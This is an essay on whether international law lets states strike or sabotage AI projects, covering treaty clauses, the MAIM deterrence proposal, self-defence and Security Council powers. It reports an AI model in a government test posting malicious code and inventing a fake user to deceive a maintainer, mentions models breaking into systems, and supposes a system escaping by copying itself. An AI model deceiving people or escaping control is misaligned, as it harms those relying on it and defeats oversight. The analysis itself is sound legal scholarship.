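### Countries that never signed

Article XII has no such basis against a country that has not joined the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. A non-party cannot commit the "violation" that Article XII requires, because it never promised to obey the limits on training. The parties also cannot give one another permission to bomb a non-party, because they cannot waive another state's right not to be bombed.

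In a reply to his critics, reposted in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, Yudkowsky agreed that most international agreements "bind only their signatories", but cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent for striking a non-signatory. As a reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected, that raid was illegal and no treaty had approved it.

A state that has withdrawn is a slightly harder case. Withdrawal normally frees a state from further duties under a treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise, as Article XV does. The other parties could argue that the state accepted this condition when it joined, but they would still have to show that its earlier consent to force remained valid despite its withdrawal and present objection.

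The difficulty would be greatest if the leading AI powers stayed out. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that does not initially depend on the superpowers' cooperation. Its members could restrict their own AI work and put pressure on the United States and China, but the agreement would not give them a right to use force against either.

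### When the treaty conflicts with the Charter

Under Article XII, parties would promise not to answer Protective Actions with reprisals or sanctions, and agree that such actions are not "an act of aggression or justification for the use of force". Article 103 of the UN Charter would override these promises wherever they conflicted with Charter obligations. If one party bombed a non-party's data centre and the Security Council ordered sanctions on the attacker, every other party would have to impose them despite Article XII. The non-party would also keep its right of self-defence and could ask its allies for help, including any that had signed the treaty.

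The parties also cannot decide for everyone else what counts as aggression. A strike is still aggression if it fits the General Assembly's 1974 definition, which covers bombing and allows no political, economic or military justification.

Peremptory norms create a more serious problem, because a treaty that conflicts with one is void, and Article 44 of the Vienna Convention rules out saving the rest by removing the offending clause. If Article XII did authorise aggression against non-parties, the training limits and inspections could therefore be void as well.

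A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading Article XII as permitting only force that is already lawful. The text partly supports this reading, because it cites Article 51 of the Charter and requires necessity and proportionality. But the clause would then give the parties no new rights against outsiders, and the legality of using force would depend on whether Article 51 covers an AI project. States cannot widen Article 51 by declaring in another treaty that it permits "pre-emptive actions".

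The Biological Weapons Convention avoids these problems because it has no clause permitting force, and even its promise of assistance is subject to the Charter. An AI treaty could similarly state that nothing in Article XII permits force contrary to the Charter, but this would remove much of the deterrence its drafters wanted.

Giving up Article XII might matter less than its supporters fear. MIRI's researchers expect the United States and China to lead the coalition, and both are permanent members of the Security Council. If the two countries agreed that a rogue project had to be stopped, they could ask the Council to authorise force under Chapter VII, which would be lawful even against a country that had not signed the agreement. They would still need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Article XII would make a practical difference mainly if the Council did not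 authorise force or there was no time to ask it, and in those cases its legal basis would be weak.

### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the AI company Scale AI. They predict that no major power will let a rival reach superintelligence alone. They expect each power to be ready to sabotage its rivals' projects, and the threat of sabotage to deter them all from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction.

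Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe measures a government could take against a rival's AI development. It would begin by spying on the developers. It might then secretly degrade a training run, for example by using an insider to corrupt the data. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on the building, which they think will probably be unnecessary. The most severe step is to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

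*Superintelligence Strategy* presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both as a forecast and as something governments should organise. Governments would tell one another which projects they would attack, build large data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying them. They would also allow inspections, so that a rival did not destroy a data centre that was only running chatbots. The paper compares this arrangement to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles.

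The case for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* is about incentives more than law. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja come close to a legal claim in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), where they write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotage can be a proportionate response. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger, but existing law does not treat building a dangerous capability as an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* also describes the sabotage as "preventive", and preventive force has the weakest legal basis.

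Even the threats could be illegal, since a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use. A government that announced it would bomb a rival's laboratory would need a legal justification for the bombing, whereas announcing that it would spy on the laboratory would not be a threat of force.

### Whether the threats would work

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that nobody could say exactly when a country had crossed that line, because a laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack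 on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be.

That is a fair answer for deterring a government that knows it is near the line. It is less useful to a government deciding whether to attack, because capabilities are hard to judge even from inside a company. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, adds that the inspection plan is circular, because governments are supposed to win access to data centres by threatening sabotage but cannot tell when to carry out the threat without that access. He also notes that some expect a recursion to move too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years.

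Sabotage may also merely delay a project. Engineers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and Abecassis says that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other and both kept going. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage would still be useful, because a government that expects it must spend money on protection and may choose less dangerous methods.

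The risk of escalation is harder to answer. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous with or without their plan, and that agreed steps give both sides a chance to stop. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the dispute:

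- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack
- a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance of success. They are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a plan can be likely to fail even when each step looks plausible.

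Delaney also observed that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects were far outside accepted behaviour. In March 2026 Iran attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, including some belonging to Amazon. These attacks make such strikes easier to imagine, but they happened during a wider war. Just Security analysed them under the law of armed conflict and did not consider whether Iran could lawfully use force against those countries. Some banks in the Emirates reported outages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). A strike meant to stop one dangerous AI project could similarly disrupt services for people who have no connection with it.

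AI development may also become harder to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to resist hacking and covert sabotage, governments will be able to threaten only missile strikes, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's work. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long.

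Better algorithms could weaken that reply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model that once required 10^24 operations would need about 4 × 10^21, which is below even the level at which their agreement would begin monitoring. They would therefore restrict research as well as chips. An air strike on a data centre would not eliminate algorithms that had already been published.

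Abecassis would act earlier, when governments could still watch the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Factories and data centres are much easier to observe than an AI system's abilities, but they are further from any harm. A government that bombed a chip factory would be attacking a plant with many peaceful customers, perhaps years before anyone used its chips to train a dangerous model.

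## Whether the law of self-defence reaches AI development

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats a strike on a superintelligence project as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that such a project anywhere would threaten every country. The claim would hold only if the project amounted to a coming armed attack, the attack were imminent, and the attacker were someone the defending state may lawfully strike.

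In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a summary of their 2024 chapter, the American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked the narrower question of whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI research. They thought the research was "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. Countermeasures require a prior breach, and in most cases they thought the research would not be unlawful intervention either, which is coercion of another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. They still thought the United States could corrupt Chinese training data if it used neither force nor coercion, since no rule forbids sabotage as such.

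Corn and Jensen wrote about a rival that wants to get ahead. People also fear AI projects for other reasons, and whether the law of self-defence applies depends on the reason.

### Attack, dominance and loss of control

Suppose the neighbour has given up anthrax and is building a large data centre to train an AI system. The neighbour may want to use the AI in an attack. For example, the AI might find software flaws that let the neighbour shut down the government's power grid and dams. The law of self-defence already covers such an attack. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever the weapon, and a cyberattack that kills enough people or destroys enough property can be an armed attack. Once the attack was imminent, the government could defend itself on the same terms as against anthrax bombs.

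Alternatively, the neighbour may have no plan to attack anyone, but expect that a far more capable AI will let it dictate terms to its rivals. The government has no right of self-defence in that case, because another state's capacity to do harm is not enough, as the United States accepted after the Osirak raid. If the neighbour later threatens to use its AI to cause destruction, the threat may be illegal, but it is not an armed attack.

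In the last case, a company in the neighbour's territory is training a system it may be unable to control. Nobody intends harm, so this case is the hardest to fit into Article 51, whose drafters had deliberate attacks in mind.

### Whether an accident can be an armed attack

Most writers on the subject think a state breaks the ban on force only if it intends to use force, and many add that it must intend to use that force against the state it hits. On that view, an AI accident could not be a use of force, let alone an armed attack.

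Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, disagrees. One of his examples is from 1999, when American pilots bombed China's embassy in Belgrade because their maps were out of date. China told the Security Council that the bombing was a blatant breach of international law, "whether deliberate or not". More recently, Australia and New Zealand have said that the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation count in deciding whether it is a use of force. The embassy example is weaker than the statements on cyber operations because, as Buchan admits, China never expressly accused the United States of breaking Article 2(4).

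Buchan would replace intention with causation, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct and that a reasonable state could have foreseen it. If a state flies a surveillance drone over another country despite a forecast of storms, and the drone crashes and kills people, the state is responsible for a use of force. It is not responsible if the forecast was good and a freak storm brought the drone down. Buchan would also hold a state responsible if it released an AI system without being reasonably confident how the system would behave, even if the system developed an ability to attack that nobody had given it.

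On this approach, the more often researchers warn publicly that they may lose control of a system, the harder it is for the state that released it to call the resulting harm unforeseeable. But this makes the state responsible for harm that has already happened, without giving other states a right to use force beforehand. Buchan is also writing about AI systems that states use in operations against or inside other countries, and he thinks that merely placing an armed system in another country's territory or networks is not yet a use of force. A model still training in its developer's own data centre is even further from being a use of force.

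Even if an accident can be a use of force, the law is unsettled on whether it can be an armed attack. International Law Blog (2026) reads the Nicaragua judgment as making an armed attack depend on scale and effects, not intention. But the *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003 suggests that intention matters, because the court remarked that nobody had shown that Iran aimed its mines specifically at the United States. Governments have also not treated large accidents as attacks. When the Chernobyl reactor spread radioactive fallout across Europe in 1986, other countries complained about the Soviet Union's late warning but did not claim that it had attacked them. An AI accident could look more like an attack than fallout does, because the system might be breaking into foreign networks one after another.

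Much smaller accidents have already happened. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with internet access. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes how the model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented a user to persuade the project's human maintainer that the code was acceptable. The institute said no harm resulted. That year, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed other tests in which their models had broken into real organisations' systems.

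These incidents were far below an armed attack. On Buchan's account, entering a computer without damaging it is not even a use of force. But the British test shows how a state could become responsible for something worse. The institute is part of the British government, so its conduct counts as Britain's. It had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left the internet connected, so Britain would have struggled to argue that serious damage was unforeseeable.

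### When a private company builds the system

Private companies develop most advanced AI, and a state is not normally responsible for their conduct. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of bodies that exercise governmental authority. It is responsible for private conduct only in a few situations, mainly if it instructed, directed or controlled the conduct (Article 8) or later adopted it as its own (Article 11).

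In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras. It did not treat their abuses as American acts, because the United States had not had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. By that high standard, a government does not become responsible for an AI company's system by giving the company cheap electricity, tax relief or a licence. It probably does if a ministry orders the training run and directs how the system will be used.

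The neighbour could still be responsible for its own failure to act. In *Corfu Channel*, the court held Albania liable although nobody proved that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI and cooperate against it. It bases this duty on human rights law and the principle that states should take precautions against serious but uncertain harm. If that is right, a government that let a reckless company carry on would be breaking the law, and other states might be able to take countermeasures. They could not use force, because failing to regulate a company is not an armed attack.

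Some governments would try to avoid the problem of attribution with the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. It holds that a state which has suffered an armed attack by a private group may strike the group in another country without that country's consent, if the country is unwilling or unable to stop the group. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, which lets a country at war act against enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral state does not stop them. Lord Ashburton argued along these lines for Britain over the *Caroline*, complaining that an American militia regiment had looked on while rebels fired across the river.

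Governments disagree about whether the "unwilling or unable" doctrine is law. The United States relied on it in 2014 when it bombed the Islamic State group in Syria, and Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia and others later did the same. Belgium argued more narrowly that Syria no longer had effective control of the territory from which the group was operating. Russia invoked the doctrine in 2002 over Chechen fighters in Georgia but rejected its use in Syria. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected to the strikes. One common objection is that the attacked state decides whether the other country is unwilling or unable, with no outside check. The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter, and in the Congo case it expressly left open how far a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

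Terranova expects armed groups to use AI in their attacks, and she worries that poor countries, which have the least means to stop them, would be bombed for being "unable" to do so. She would limit the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to unwilling states.

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine does not give a government legal grounds to bomb an AI company. It concerns where a state may use force after a private group has attacked it, and it does not turn a dangerous business into an armed attack. A country that lets a company train a risky model is unwilling to stop the research, but there is not yet an attack for it to stop. If refusing to regulate were enough, any state that feared superintelligence could claim a right to bomb data centres in the United States.

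### Forecasts as evidence of imminence

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on human feedback and had just joined OpenAI's board, gave three public lectures in Toronto. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and Field reports that he saw meaningful risks even in the next six to twelve months. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant by a takeover that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

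Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The second figure is higher because a system could have that power and never use it.

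Few witnesses are better qualified than Christiano, and a government would be foolish to ignore him. But his warning does not show that an attack is imminent in the sense of being about to happen. He names no particular system, country or date, and a 10 per cent chance of a takeover within a year means that one probably will not occur in that time. His warning also does not describe the certain and inevitable peril that the International Court of Justice required in the Danube dam case, since he believes developers can still reduce the danger.

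The argument is stronger under the looser tests of Bethlehem and Wilmshurst, which take into account how grave an attack would be, because few harms could be graver than this one. But both writers were describing attacks by an adversary, and both still required force to be necessary.

Necessity is a serious obstacle. Suppose five companies in different countries contribute equally to the 10 per cent risk. Bombing one would remove about two percentage points at most, and less if its engineers joined the other four or if the others sped up. The raid might also start a war between nuclear powers. According to Patel, Christiano himself proposed a less drastic step, in which the companies would pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A government that cites his forecast to justify an air strike would have to explain why it had not first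 tried to get that pause.

Evidence about a particular system would be much stronger than a general forecast. If tests showed that a model could disable foreign power grids and had already tried to escape from its developer's computers, other governments would at least know which project to worry about, and could demand that its developer stop.

### One AI project at five stages

To see what each reading of imminence would allow, suppose the neighbouring state runs the project itself, so attribution is not in doubt. It builds the data centre and begins training. Tests then show that the system can shut down other countries' power grids, which would kill many people. The neighbour's leaders might secretly decide that in a month they will use this ability against the government considering force. Or they might plan no attack but lose control of the system, which starts copying itself onto computers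 elsewhere. As with the anthrax plant, the table assumes that the neighbour has attacked nobody before and that force meets the other conditions of self-defence.

| Stage | Attack must have begun | Attack must be about to happen | Last window (2003 version) | US strategy of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster built | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Training begun | No | No | No | Arguably |
| Dangerous ability found | No | No | No | Yes, if the neighbour is hostile |
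| Plan to use it | No | Not while the attack is weeks away | Yes, if the decision is irrevocable and no later chance will come | Yes |
| System out of control | Only once it causes destruction on the scale of an armed attack, and only if an accident can count | Only if such destruction is about to happen, and only if an accident can count | Doubtful, because nobody has committed to an attack | Arguably, though its authors had hostile states and terrorists in mind |

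The later version of the last-window test, which requires only intent and capacity, could permit a strike when the dangerous ability is found, if there is good evidence that the neighbour means to use it. No version would permit a strike merely because the data centre exists, although the data centre is what outsiders can see most easily.

Force may also be useless by the time the law would allow it. Once the system has copied itself onto computers in other countries, destroying the original data centre will not stop it, so the strike would not be necessary in the legal sense. Before that point, the neighbour also has strong reason to want the system shut down. If the neighbour asks for help or agrees to a strike on its data centre, the government does not need Article 51, because force used with the territorial state's consent does not break the ban on the use of force. The difficult case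 is a neighbour that refuses because it does not believe the danger is real. The government could then plead a state of necessity, but that plea cannot excuse aggression.

### How AI differs from a biological weapon

As of early December 2026, no treaty bans the development of advanced AI or limits how capable it may be. The government that feared an anthrax plant, by contrast, could accuse its neighbour of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes licensing schemes and an international agency for AI, modelled on the IAEA, as proposals. It also records that about 68,000 people had signed a call in late 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely and the public supports it.

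The existing binding rules have other aims. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not cap what they may build, and it is not a promise to states outside the Union. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage in the life of a military AI system, but this restated existing law without adding a limit.

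Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that there is a wider gap, because the law deals with starting and fighting wars but neglects peacetime preparation, when designers build choices into military technology that will shape how it is later used. He is right that there is a gap, but it doesn't help a government justify a strike, because under the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment a state may build what it has not agreed to give up.

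The one exception is a state that uses AI to help design a biological weapon. That state is already breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons by any method. Other parties could complain to the Security Council about the project, but they still could not lawfully bomb it.

The purpose of an AI programme is also harder to prove than that of a germ programme. Unexplained quantities of material can reveal a germ weapons programme, as the missing growth media did in Iraq. Companies can find ordinary commercial uses for almost any number of computer chips, so a large stock of them does not reveal a weapons programme. A model that is good at repairing software will also be good at finding the flaws that let an attacker in. Most of the work in a large data centre is likely to be civilian, and bombing the centre would cut off customers who have nothing to do with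 the dangerous model.

People who fear losing control of AI believe a system built to cure diseases could be as dangerous as one built for war, so the draft treaties limit computing power regardless of purpose. Such a limit might be easier to enforce than the Biological Weapons Convention, which depends on a programme's purpose, something inspectors cannot observe. They can count chips and estimate how much computation a training run used. A treaty of this kind would bind only the states that joined it.

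### Data centres as targets in a war

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an attack damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres, and counts all three as targets. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says the drone in Bahrain may have been aimed at something nearby. Later attacks did more damage in Bahrain, and American and Israeli forces reportedly hit at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut.

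Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may target a building only if it is a military objective. The building must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that runs an army's AI systems or stores its intelligence would normally qualify. Just Security explains that the particular building has to serve the armed forces, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. It is also not enough that the building once trained a military AI model, if the armed forces no longer use it.

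No public evidence shows that any country's forces were using the centres that Iran hit. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker must establish that role before it strikes. On the prevailing view, an attacker that is in doubt must treat a building as civilian. Opinio Juris considers the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Just Security more cautiously says they were unlawful if the centres had no military use and were not about to acquire one.

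Lawyers disagree about what Iran had to count as civilian harm if soldiers and civilians shared the buildings. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they do not count damage to civilian servers inside it against the attack. The ICRC would count that damage. On either view, the attacker must consider people hurt inside or nearby. The military advantage it can claim may also be small, because cloud companies keep copies of data in several places.

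All of this analysis takes the war as given. In a separate guide to targeting in the same war, Just Security's contributors take the view that the American and Israeli attack on Iran broke Article 2(4), but say this does not change either side's duties in choosing targets.

A government therefore may not start a war to destroy a data centre just because the centre would be a lawful target during one. Any army barracks is a military objective, but that does not permit a surprise attack on one in peacetime. If the neighbour's generals plan their operations on its new AI system, the government could probably bomb the data centre that runs it once the two countries were at war, but it could not lawfully start a war for that reason.

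The law on when states may use force might also permit an attack that the law on targeting forbids. Suppose a private company is training a system that might escape its control, and some reading of Article 51 gives the government a right to use force. If the company does no military work, its data centre contributes nothing to military action and would seem to be a civilian object, which no one may attack. A lawyer could reply that a system about to cause mass destruction becomes a military objective through its use. But states wrote the definition of a military objective with an enemy's war effort in mind, not a company that has lost control of its product.

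### A finding by the Security Council

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Security Council need only find a threat to the peace. It does not have to identify an attacker, and the Charter does not require anyone to have intended the threat. In September 2014, in Resolution 2177, the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. If a virus that nobody released can be such a threat, an AI system that nobody can control can be one too. However, the Council asked for medical help in that resolution and did not invoke Chapter VII, so the resolution is a precedent for finding a threat, but not for authorising force.

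The Security Council has debated AI since July 2023 but has not declared AI development a threat to the peace. If it did, it could begin with measures short of force under Article 41. These could include ordering a project to stop, forbidding every country to sell the project chips, or requiring all states to control AI developers on their territory, much as Resolution 1540 requires them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. If the Council judged such measures inadequate, it could authorise a strike under Article 42. After the dispute over Iraq, its members would probably want the resolution to specify the facility and when the authorisation ends.

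Such a resolution would overcome most of the difficulties with Article 51. The Council could act against a private company's project years before any harm, if a forecast persuaded enough of its members. The law of armed conflict would still apply to an authorised strike, so whoever carried it out would have to show that the data centre was a lawful target.

The obstacle to Security Council action is the veto, because the United States and China have the leading AI companies and each can veto any measure against its own companies. The Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain would not stop them, because it does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII. Britain, France and Russia could also block a resolution to protect an ally or their own AI industry. The Council is therefore least likely to act where the most capable systems are being built, and most likely to act against a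 project in a country that none of the five permanent members wants to protect.
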